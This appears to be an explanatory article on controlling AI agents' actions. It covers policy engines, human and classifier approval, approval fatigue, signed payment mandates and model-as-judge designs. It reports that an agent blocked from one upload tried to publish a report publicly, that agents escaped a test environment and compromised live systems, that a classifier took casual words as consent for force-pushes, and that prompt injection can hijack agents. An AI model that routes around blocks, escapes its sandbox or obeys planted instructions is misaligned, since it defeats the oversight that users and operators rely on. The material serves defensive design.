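A program that refused everything would have scored slightly higher than FAVA on the first group. FAVA deliberately blocks actions whose risk is unclear. Zhang and colleagues trace the errors to the model's extraction, such as when the model treated an offensive phrase quoted in an apology as new abuse. The solver can prove that an action fits the graph, but it can't prove that the graph matches what people wrote.

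### Checking a translated rule before use

A developer can look for these faults in three stages, starting with the cheapest.

Static checks should confirm that the tools named in each rule exist, that they have the arguments the rule reads, and that the agent can still call any tool needed to lift a block. Rules that require confirmation should cover only tools that change something.

The developer should also check how the rules work together. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to search for any situation that the rules permit but a separate safety requirement forbids. If the shop requires a supervisor for every refund of $500 or more, the solver might find that a second rule, for damaged goods, allows refunds of any size without one. Running an ordinary refund from start to finish would reveal many cases where two rules block each other.

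**2. Replaying past sessions** can catch faulty rules that pass every static check. A telecom policy told the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". NOMOS turned this into a rule against sending a request while a bill was overdue, the opposite of what the policy meant.

Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rule to recorded sessions in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to restoring a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls, so the developer should count refusals separately for each pair of rule and tool. A high count is a reason to inspect the rule but doesn't prove that it is wrong, because a session can succeed even if one of its calls broke the policy.

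Replay should also include sessions that went badly, because a rule that never blocks anything looks harmless when replayed only on successful ones. When the researchers compiled policies for other AgentDojo tasks without one of the static checks, some rules never blocked anything because they read a field that the tool didn't have.

**3. A person should read the rules beside the policy.** The reader should look for rules that cover too much or too little, and for policy sentences that have no rule. The airline rule on basic economy covers too much. It blocks every call to the tool that changes flights on such a booking, but the agent needs the same tool to change only the cabin, which another clause allows if the flights stay the same. The hand-written rules used for measurement contained the same mistake, so the reader needs the whole policy, not only the sentence attached to the rule.

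This reading is necessary even with a formal proof. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a precise specification from the policy, then writes a checking program and a Lean proof that the program matches the specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy.

A few test cases make the reading easier. For the shop's refund rule, the reader could write down the expected answer for an order of $499.99, an order of exactly $500, a trainee's request, and a call that gives the amount as $80 for an order that cost $620. If the engine gives a different answer, either the translation is wrong or the handbook needs a clearer sentence.

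## Having a person or a second model approve actions

The shop's rules permit the mistaken refund of order 4417, but the worker knows which lamp broke. The worker could stop the refund if the runtime required confirmation before paying it.

Approval helps only if the approver knows the missing fact. The supervisor can judge whether a $620 refund is sensible, but she knows which lamp broke only if the worker tells her, so the worker is the better approver for catching this mistake.

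### What the approver needs to see

The runtime could show the worker the raw call:

```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_number": 4417}}
```

The worker would have to know from memory which lamp has that number. A readable summary could look like this:

```
Refund order 4417 in full: $80 to Dana
Item:          lamp
Also on file:  order 4471, lamp, $620
Can be undone: no

[Refund 4417]   [Choose 4471]   [Cancel]
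```

The line about the other order matters most. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. The call doesn't mention order 4471, so a plain-English summary of the call alone would hide the choice from the worker. The line about undoing follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions.

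The second button lets the worker correct the action as well as refuse it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a similar option, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A developer can ask the user for confirmation, or return control to a person who can change the values before anything runs.

Ordinary code should write the summary, using the order number in the pending call and the shop's database. If the model wrote it, the summary might read "Refund Dana's broken lamp", and the worker would approve it even if the call named a different order. An attacker who has influenced the model could make it describe a harmful call as harmless. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such summaries, which exploit reviewers' tendency to trust automated output.

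The action that runs must also be the one the person approved. When the person approves a call, the runtime can store that exact call and refuse to apply the approval to any other. If the model then changes the order number, it needs a new approval.

Shell commands are much harder to summarise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents working with files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

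### How often people catch a bad action

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of prompts for single actions. Careful users would do the same if only 3 prompts in 100 deserved a refusal, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

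The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. The option to reject a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for these settings. Many rejections may therefore be ordinary revisions, and the 39% isn't a rate of detected dangers.

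To measure how well people detect danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block an action.

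The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

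Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The 13.6% probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so some may have approved commands they would otherwise have refused. The study also used only plainly dangerous commands, which suits a classifier trained to recognise them. It didn't test mistakes like refunding the wrong lamp, where the action looks ordinary and only the user knows it is wrong.

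Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

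| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and sends the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The plain descriptions may partly explain the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%, but the sessions were also short, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. The participants' idea of overreach also differed from the study's. When asked about every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome, but only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

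The least expected result is that participants who set rules in advance approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

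More prompts can therefore mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines, and concludes that safety is highest with fewer than one prompt per action. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer 90% of dangerous actions and so few harmless ones that the reviewer stays alert. By a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, the reviewer then catches 0.9 × 17% ≈ 15% of all dangerous actions, compared with 5% for someone who has already answered 50 prompts.

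Reviewers also need an incentive to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks and choosing an approver who doesn't benefit from the approval. If the shop paid its supervisor by the number of cases closed, she would have an incentive to approve refunds quickly. Developers should also be careful about letting agents learn from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so it isn't good evidence that the user wants the agent to stop asking.

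### A second model as the approver

Claude Code now starts most sessions in auto mode, where the classifier replaces most of the prompts. Fixed rules still run first.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's instruction file. The software removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

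The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a value came from. If the shop used this design, the classifier would receive the worker's sentence and the call for order 4417, but not the lookup result that lists two lamps, so it couldn't determine which order was right. But Anthropic's rule treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised. Because the worker named neither order, the classifier would block a refund for either one, and the agent would have to ask the worker.

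The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers yes or no with a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage examines the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
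|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable. In a job with 200 ordinary actions that need review, the first stage alone would block about 17, while both stages together would block about one. However, adding the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through than using the first stage alone.

The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could be from 10% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the classifier after the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial cases, reducing the share it missed from 12% to 7%. Those cases differ from the 52 real ones, so the figures don't show how far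 the 17% has fallen.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something in the conversation as consent. When one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, the classifier treated this as permission for the agent's force-push, a command that overwrites the history of a shared branch. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it harmed.

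Anthropic's current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent, requiring the user's message to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't lift a block, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. By this standard, "sort out Dana's lamp" would not authorise a $620 refund, but "refund order 4471" would. The classifier still has to interpret the words, so it can make the same kind of mistake.

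The classifier also enforces prohibitions that the user states in the conversation. If the user says "don't push", it blocks every push until the user lifts the ban. But the ban exists only in the conversation, and the software may drop it when shortening a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. This avoids interrupting the user, but the next attempt can be worse. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. The classifier blocked that attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

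A classifier can also stop some prompt injection attacks. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks against each of several coding agents. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% of the time when a reviewing model checked its actions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode explains only a little of that result, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

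Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Signed approval for purchases

When a user approves an agent's purchase by clicking on their own screen, the shop and the payment companies can't see what the user agreed to. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard first announced in September 2025, turns the approval into a signed document that these companies can check.

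AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this document a mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be closed, authorising one specific purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent will complete later. Users sign closed mandates when they are present at the checkout, or open ones in advance if they want the agent to buy alone.

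Suppose Dana asks her own shopping agent to replace the lamp with a particular model once it costs $600 or less:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They allow one lamp of that model, from either of two shops, for at most $600, within a week.
2. A Trusted Surface shows Dana these limits. This is a screen run by ordinary code, and the protocol forbids the use of a language model in it. Dana approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
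3. When the price drops, one of the shops sends the agent a signed checkout with the lamp and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider, which holds Dana's card details, checks the amount and the payee against her limits. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the item, the quantity and its own name against Dana's limits and requests the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.

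AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines each limit in a form that code can evaluate. Dana's price limit, in cents, would be:

```json
{"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 60000}
```

If c₁, …, cₙ are the limits in an open mandate, a closed mandate m passes only if

c₁(m) ∧ c₂(m) ∧ … ∧ cₙ(m),

and a limit that the checking software doesn't recognise counts as false. Both closed mandates also contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if any detail of the checkout changes. The agent therefore can't reuse an approval for one shopping basket to pay for another.

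An earlier version of AP2 could carry the user's request as free text, such as "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". An ordinary program can't check whether shoes are cool. In the current version, the user approves a list of acceptable products, and the merchant checks product numbers against that list. If a merchant can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final checkout.

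The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the process as a possible attacker. They argue that the limits restrict how bad the outcome can be even when the model chooses badly. That holds for a single purchase if the limits are tight and every company performs its checks. A hijacked agent could still pick the more expensive of the two shops, but it couldn't spend $700 or buy a television.

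The protection is weaker against repeated purchases. The agent must not use an open mandate for a second checkout unless it has received a rejection of the first. But AP2 allows payment companies to refuse overlapping mandates without requiring them to. The documentation suggests that ordinary code, which the model can't override, should check each mandate before signing it.

Dana also has to check the limits on the screen before she signs, because the agent drafts them. If the agent has misunderstood which lamp she wants and she doesn't notice, the signed mandate will contain the wrong product number and every later check will pass. She is more likely to notice than a programmer facing a fiftieth approval prompt, because she approves one short list for the whole task.

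### Choosing who approves which actions

The choice depends mainly on who has the necessary information, how often the action occurs, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Approver | Suitable actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Actions that change nothing, that anyone can easily undo, or that a fixed rule can settle | Looking up Dana's orders |
| Classifier | Frequent and varied actions whose danger is apparent from the command and the user's request | Shell commands in a coding agent |
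| Person | Infrequent actions that depend on something only that person knows | Choosing which lamp to refund |
| Both | Rare actions that could do serious and permanent damage | Deleting a live database |

The evidence for using both a person and a classifier is weaker than it may seem, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught only six commands that the classifier had missed. The argument for using both assumes a person who, unlike the testers, is responsible for the system, sees few prompts, and might know something the classifier can't learn from the conversation, such as which database the customers are using.

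Claude Code also lets the user approve a plan and then have the classifier review the individual steps. People seem most willing to give their attention to the plan, but a plan can omit the detail that matters. For example, "Find Dana's lamp order and refund it" sounds sensible but doesn't specify which of the two lamps to refund.

The shop doesn't need a classifier for refunds, as long as the worker confirms the order and the supervisor sees the same summary before approving the $620.

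## Deciding how much to leave to the model

So far, the model at Dana's shop writes the refund call, code applies the $500 limit, and the worker confirms the order. People who build and study agents disagree about this division of work. Many security engineers want the model only to translate requests into calls. Some researchers would also let it judge whether an action is permissible, because written rules don't cover every case. An older argument is that the worker should press a button instead, with no model involved.

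### The argument for translation only

Windley gives a short version of this argument in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, from December 2025. It has three premises:

1. Decisions about authority have to be consistent, and an auditor has to be able to check them.
2. A language model's output varies, and text can sway it.
3. A separate program can make these decisions instead.

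The model should write the action, and a program should decide whether it runs. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) report a "broad consensus" that a model should not authorise its own actions. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) calls a language model "a useful proposer but a poor place to store final authority". *ResidualAuth* (2026), which tests permissions that a user can withdraw, also recommends enforcing them outside the model. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Jaloza (2026) of Microsoft describes the same approach for an agent that looks after cloud systems.

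The need for consistency is clearest in an audit. WorkOS's *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026) imagines a regulator who asks a company to prove that its support agent did not open a certain customer's billing record on a certain day. If the rule was a sentence in the prompt, the company has no record of a decision, because no separate decision was made. A policy engine can log who made the request, the tool and arguments in the call, the policy version that applied, and the result.

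But a rule can be applied consistently and still be wrong. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured how often this happens when a model writes the rules in a single attempt. The code had the wrong meaning for 62.5% of the policies that were supposed to deny something, typically because it contained no working prohibition. The model also dropped the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that had one. At Dana's shop, the code for "workers may refund orders in their own region" could omit the region condition and let workers refund any order, and the log entries would still look orderly.

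Defenders of the position can reply that a faulty rule fails the same way every time, so one test can expose it and one edit can fix it, whereas a model's mistake may occur once in fifty cases and not recur when someone investigates. This is a good reply as long as somebody runs the right test. A rule that has lost a condition still allows everything it should, so ordinary use won't reveal the fault. To find it, the developer has to try refunds that the rule should refuse.

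Zisad and Hasan (2026) point out in *LLMAC* that software can pick the most probable token every time, in which case identical requests should get identical answers. But two requests that mean the same thing can still get different answers if they are worded differently. In the help-desk tests, one change of wording led GPT-4.1 to leave a restriction out of most of its access rules. The policy engine at Dana's shop receives a price and a role, so the worker's phrasing can't affect how it applies the limit.

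Attackers can also write text to manipulate a model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rule in the prompt relies on the same model that reads untrusted text, so a successful injection can disable the rule too. The paper also cites tests in which a model's refusal in words did not reliably predict whether it would avoid making the forbidden call.

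### Whether a separate check is enough

Windley's design checks permissions before building the prompt, so the model receives only data the user may see. This suits a system that answers questions. But an agent picks values such as an order number after it has started reading, so the system has to check permissions again at every tool call.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found deterministic enforcement in twelve of the research systems it reviewed. The count includes systems that ask the user to decide but excludes any in which a model writes the enforcement code. None of the reviewed systems came with a proof that its enforcement was correct.

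Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda measured the benefits and drawbacks of a separate check. They put a proxy between agents and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. The proxy checks each call and removes protected records and fields from the reply before the model reads it. The researchers counted a failure when protected data reached the agent or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. Across 3,621 trials with four models, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% with instructions alone to 0.2% with the proxy added.

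The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the requests they no longer fulfilled had depended on data they shouldn't have read, and the share of runs that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. Four answers still contained a protected value that the agent had inferred from other information. The proxy enforces whatever limit the data's owner writes, and Millstone and colleagues leave it to a person to choose the right limit.

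A more basic objection is that some limits depend on meaning, which no rule captures. WorkOS, which sells permission software, replies that most of these cases seem to need judgement only because the policy engine lacks data. For example, code can enforce a rule that an agent may delete only documents owned by the person it works for, once the policy engine has a record of who owns each document. WorkOS gives no count to support "most", but the shop's rules fit the pattern, since code could block a refund for the intact lamp if it had a damage report.

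WorkOS accepts that rules can't settle every case. An action can satisfy every rule and still defeat the purpose of the task, or combine permissions in a way nobody foresaw. It can also be unclear when an exact limit applies. With the $500 cap, someone still has to decide whether "make it right with Dana" asks for a refund at all.

Bhatia and Neuman think no check can settle such cases. A program can confirm afterwards whether a call stayed within its budget, but nobody can confirm as reliably that it did what the user wanted, because the user's feedback is only a rough guide and is influenced by the outcome. They recommend reporting a pass or fail for the rules separately from an estimate of whether the action matches the user's intent, and stating that the estimate is uncertain. If they are right, the objection shows that a rule check is incomplete, but not that a model should make the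 final decision, since the model's answer would also be an estimate.

ActGov, the system from Zhang and colleagues that searches rules for gaps, offers a compromise. While the agent works, a model reads the context and fills in a fixed form with a limited set of values, such as whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. A rule then makes the decision based on the form. The shop could have a model read Dana's emails and record "damage reported" as yes, no or unclear, with a rule that permits refunds only for yes. A dishonest email couldn't change the rule, but it could still lead the model to record the wrong value.

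Bhatia and Neuman describe another problem, which arises when the check works correctly. In their example, a user asks an agent to secure a rental flat, and the agent pays a holding deposit that the user loses if the application fails. The letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. The user's security monitor rightly stops the process, which protects the user's data but loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or accepted the intrusion to save the money.

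They would keep the check outside the model and attach a recovery step to the permission. At the shop, a refused refund could automatically open a case for the supervisor. They also hypothesize that easy recovery would tempt developers to neglect the first check.

### The argument for letting the model judge

The opposing argument has three premises: rules cannot foresee every case, turning a request into an action already involves deciding whatever the request leaves open, and models judge well enough to be useful.

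*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim about foresight with the example of phone apps that ask for access to a camera or a contact list. A sensible answer depends on the app, what the user is doing and how much that user cares about privacy, and no list covers every combination. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point about the company's models in general, telling Fortune (2026) that they should "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

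Anthropic's constitution for Claude only partly supports letting a model decide permissions. It says that judgement adapts to new situations but is somewhat less predictable, transparent and easy to evaluate than rules. It also says that clear rules make the most sense when errors are severe or when individual judgement may not be robust enough. Deleting a customer database by mistake would clearly be a severe error.

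LLMAC gives less support for leaving access decisions to a model than its results suggest. Zisad and Hasan trained a model with 7 billion parameters to replace several kinds of access control with one decision layer. It reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the best traditional method they tested. The test used seven written policies for handling homework, such as a rule that grading needs at least two reviews. A program computed the right answers from those policies, so applying them directly in code would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that a model can learn rules, but not that it can handle cases the rules leave out.

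The premise about translation is harder to dispute. Zhu and Cai give the example of "Handle my travel", which leaves open the spending limit, the acceptable airports and whether a non-refundable ticket is all right. An agent settles all three when it books a flight. At Dana's shop, the model's choice between 4417 and 4471 even determines whether the supervisor reviews the case.

Zhu and Cai draw the opposite conclusion from how much requests leave open. They want the limits written down outside natural language, as named resources, permitted operations, and caps on value and time. The model can then choose a flight below the cap without also choosing the cap. Surapani and colleagues warn that letting the model set both would be circular, because a manipulated prompt could expand the model's authority. They suggest having the user approve a readable summary of the limits, or using pre-approved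 templates for common tasks.

### How well models judge

Groschupp and colleagues collected 14,682 permission decisions from phone users, along with 307 short statements from users about their attitudes to privacy. Models' decisions matched those of the majority of users on up to 86% of the tasks, but matched individual users' decisions less often. Giving a model the user's privacy statement raised agreement only slightly on average, from 66.5% to 70.4% with GPT-4o, and lowered it for some users.

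When users disagreed with the model about whether to allow access, the researchers showed them the model's reasoning, and users then preferred the model's decision 49% of the time. They switched to its decision more often when it was stricter than their own (60%) than when it was more permissive (27%). Some of the users who switched had probably overlooked something, but a well-written explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer. Bhatia and Neuman argue that feedback in general measures what users will tolerate more than what they meant.

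Groschupp and colleagues also let the model pass uncertain cases to the user. With the strictest confidence threshold for allowing access and a looser one for denying it, GPT-4o decided 64% of the cases and left the rest to the user. It never allowed access that the user had refused, but in 30% of the cases it decided, it denied access that the user had allowed.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, go further and train the permission decision into the model that acts. They attach permission labels to users, tools and documents. Before it answers or calls a tool, the model has to write a short review that lists the labels the task requires, lists the labels the user holds, and states whether they match. If X is the input, T the review and Y the answer or call, the model learns to produce

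π(Y, T | X) = π(T | X) × π(Y | X, T),

where π is the probability the model assigns. It writes the review first, and the answer depends on it. The training examples include users who hold every required label, users who hold only the wrong ones, and members of the public who hold none. In the last two cases the model learns to refuse. At the shop, a trainee with the label "orders: read" might ask for a refund, which requires "orders: write". The model would write that the labels don't match and decline.

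Li and colleagues tested this on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On requests for phone actions, authorised users got the correct call 94.5% to 96.1% of the time, about the same as with ordinary training. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. The researchers also tried to extract restricted knowledge with persuasion and known jailbreaks, which succeeded at most 0.27% of the time when the user held the wrong labels. The smallest model did worse with members of the public, complying with 6.5% of their requests without any attack and up to 9.1% under one kind of attack.

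A further experiment tested whether the written review affected the decision. When the researchers inserted a false statement into the review, such as a permission mismatch that didn't exist, the refusal rate on legitimate requests rose from 0% to 100%. The review therefore controls the decision, which is useful to an auditor, but anything that corrupts the review can also change the decision.

For a tool call, the rule that the model learns is simple. If C_required is the set of labels the task needs and C_user the set the user holds, the call may go ahead only if

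C_required ⊆ C_user.

Someone outside the model still has to assign the labels, and code can compare them without error. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with such code for tool calls. Their training is more useful for protecting what a model knows. A gate in front of a tool can block a refund, but it can't hold back a fact that is already in the model's weights. Only something that understands a question can tell which subject it belongs to.

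### Shared errors, manipulation and responsibility

A model that judges actions may make the same mistakes as the model that proposes them. Zhu and Cai note that copies of one model with different role names share training data, prompts and sources, so their errors are correlated. Suppose the shop's model proposes the wrong refund in 5% of cases. A judge that misses one error in ten leaves 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of cases wrong. If the judge reads the same misleading order note as the first model and misses eight errors in ten, 4% of cases stay wrong. A different model with different information should catch more of the errors.

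The same concern applies when a model drafts the rules. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) criticises ActGov for having a model propose policies based partly on records of past attacks, which contain the attackers' text. In the fully automated version, the model proposes the policies meant to control it, and no administrator confirms them.

Groschupp and colleagues assumed that apps would not try to trick the model, so their results don't show how the model would handle an app that did. The attacks on Chain-of-Authorization came from the user's prompt, not from text planted in a document or tool result. WorkOS objects that adding a second model only gives an attacker another model to try to manipulate.

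That objection is weaker if the model can refuse an action but never permit one. Let R(a) mean that the rules allow action a, and J(a) that the judging model approves it. The runtime can require

R(a) ∧ J(a).

When the runtime requires approval from both the rules and the model judge, R(a) ∧ J(a), before taking an action a, an attacker who controls the judge can't get through anything the rules forbid. If either approval were enough, R(a) ∨ J(a), the same attacker could get any action through. WorkOS recommends much the same limit, letting a model flag, score or propose but never authorize an action. The drawback is that an overcautious or manipulated judge can block legitimate work.

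The last difficulty is deciding who is responsible for a decision. Zisad and Hasan list their model's plain-language explanation of each decision as an advantage. But the same model generates the explanation, which may not describe what produced the decision. Chain-of-Authorization has better evidence on this point because changing the review changed the outcome.

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suggests that a developer such as Anthropic could defend itself after an accident by arguing that training the model to use judgement was the most reasonable way to reduce harm, since no rulebook anticipates every danger. That defence might help the developer, but Dana's shop still wouldn't know who approved a refund, and somebody there would still have to take responsibility for letting the model approve refunds at all. WorkOS says logs should distinguish "the model refused"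 from "the policy refused", because a new version of the model might answer differently.

### The argument for forms and buttons

Both of these positions assume that the worker types a sentence. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued against that assumption in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He argued that a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and that those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought people who blamed formal notation for making computers hard to use, and hoped for machines that would accept ordinary language, had misunderstood what the notation does. In his view, the "naturalness" of ordinary language is largely the ease with which people can say things whose nonsense isn't obvious.

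He also doubted that ordinary language would save any work. An interface divides the work between person and machine, but it also adds work, and a bad one can leave both with more to do. Agent systems support this to some extent, since clarifying questions, confirmation screens and tests of faithfulness are all work that a menu of Dana's orders would mostly avoid.

A menu can be worth the extra time even if it rarely prevents a mistake. If choosing an order from a menu takes the worker five seconds longer than typing a sentence, the added time costs about four cents at $30 an hour. If a mistaken refund costs the shop $80, the menu saves money if it prevents more than one mistake in about 1,900 refunds. People also sometimes click on the wrong line, so the menu has to prevent more mistakes than it causes.

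Real requests vary too much for forms. No form could cover everything a programmer asks of a coding agent, for example. Customers describe situations, as Rasa found with "I lost my wallet", and a menu helps only people who already know which task they need. Small classifiers accept free wording, but they pick one label from a fixed list, so they can't handle requests the list doesn't cover.

Tool calling also keeps more of the formal notation Dijkstra defended than the phrase "natural language programming" suggests. The worker writes loosely, but the payment service still receives a typed call with one order number in it. Dijkstra's objection therefore applies mainly to the step in between, where the model turns a sentence about a lamp into an order number and a mistake isn't obvious. Showing the worker the order before paying it lets them check the formal version.

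So the argument for forms holds where someone can list the requests, but not where they are too varied to list. Many systems get both kinds of request. The shop could put a refund button beside each order and keep the model for workers who don't know where to start. A classifier could send routine messages straight to a fixed process and pass anything it doesn't recognise to the model.

### Whether better models change the answer

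The case for using the model only to translate requests depends partly on models being unreliable, and they are becoming more reliable. Zhu and Cai separate three kinds of improvement that people often treat as one. A model can choose better actions, the software around it can offer more actions, or the checks on authority, results and recovery can improve. The first two can improve without the third. How well a model reasons doesn't determine its authority to act, so even a weak model can hold powerful credentials.

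Models may already apply a complete set of rules as well as code does. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same facts and instructions to a logic program, a hand-written scoring program and a language model. All three judged 20 of 20 tool-use scenarios correctly. This is a small sample, and a judge that errs 10% of the time would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of actions. In that test, having complete rules mattered more than what applied them.

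Even if a future model never misread a rule and no text could mislead it, the supervisor would still have authority over refunds of $500 or more. The shop requires a second person so that nobody both requests and approves a large refund, and this applies even if the worker knows more about Dana's lamps than the supervisor does. *Subjects, Not Authors* similarly rejects model judgement in enforcement on principle, without arguing about how often it fails.

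The shop could still give the agent more room if it has a good record, for example by raising its limit from $500 to $800. Zhu and Cai call this approach justified delegation. They would widen what an agent may do only where evidence shows that it performs well, stays within its authority, reveals its failures and can return to a safe state. The shop would still set the limit, and code can enforce the higher one just as easily.

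Better models can also make limits set outside the model more important, because they may find ways around restrictions that a weaker model would miss. *Agent harness engineering* (Vaykhansky and Shaket, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which highly capable agents escaped a test environment, reached the internet and compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

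As models improve, there is therefore more reason to let them judge what the rules leave open, such as whether a permitted action would defeat the purpose of a task. Improvement is a much weaker reason to let them set or waive the limits.

### Applying the arguments to three actions

Bhatia and Neuman treat reversibility as the main measure of risk because it determines whether a mistake can be fixed. Code can make more of the decisions when the rules are clear, but a model is needed to translate requests that vary widely. Exposure to outside text matters most when an agent can also read private data and send messages out. Millstone and colleagues advise removing or guarding at least one of these three conditions.

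| | Refunding one order | Deleting a live database | Adding a calendar entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can someone undo it?** | Seldom, once the money has gone | Only from a separate backup | Yes, until it sends invitations |
| **How clear are the rules?** | Clear on price and role, silent on which lamp broke | Very clear: named people only, and rarely | Few rules, many personal preferences |
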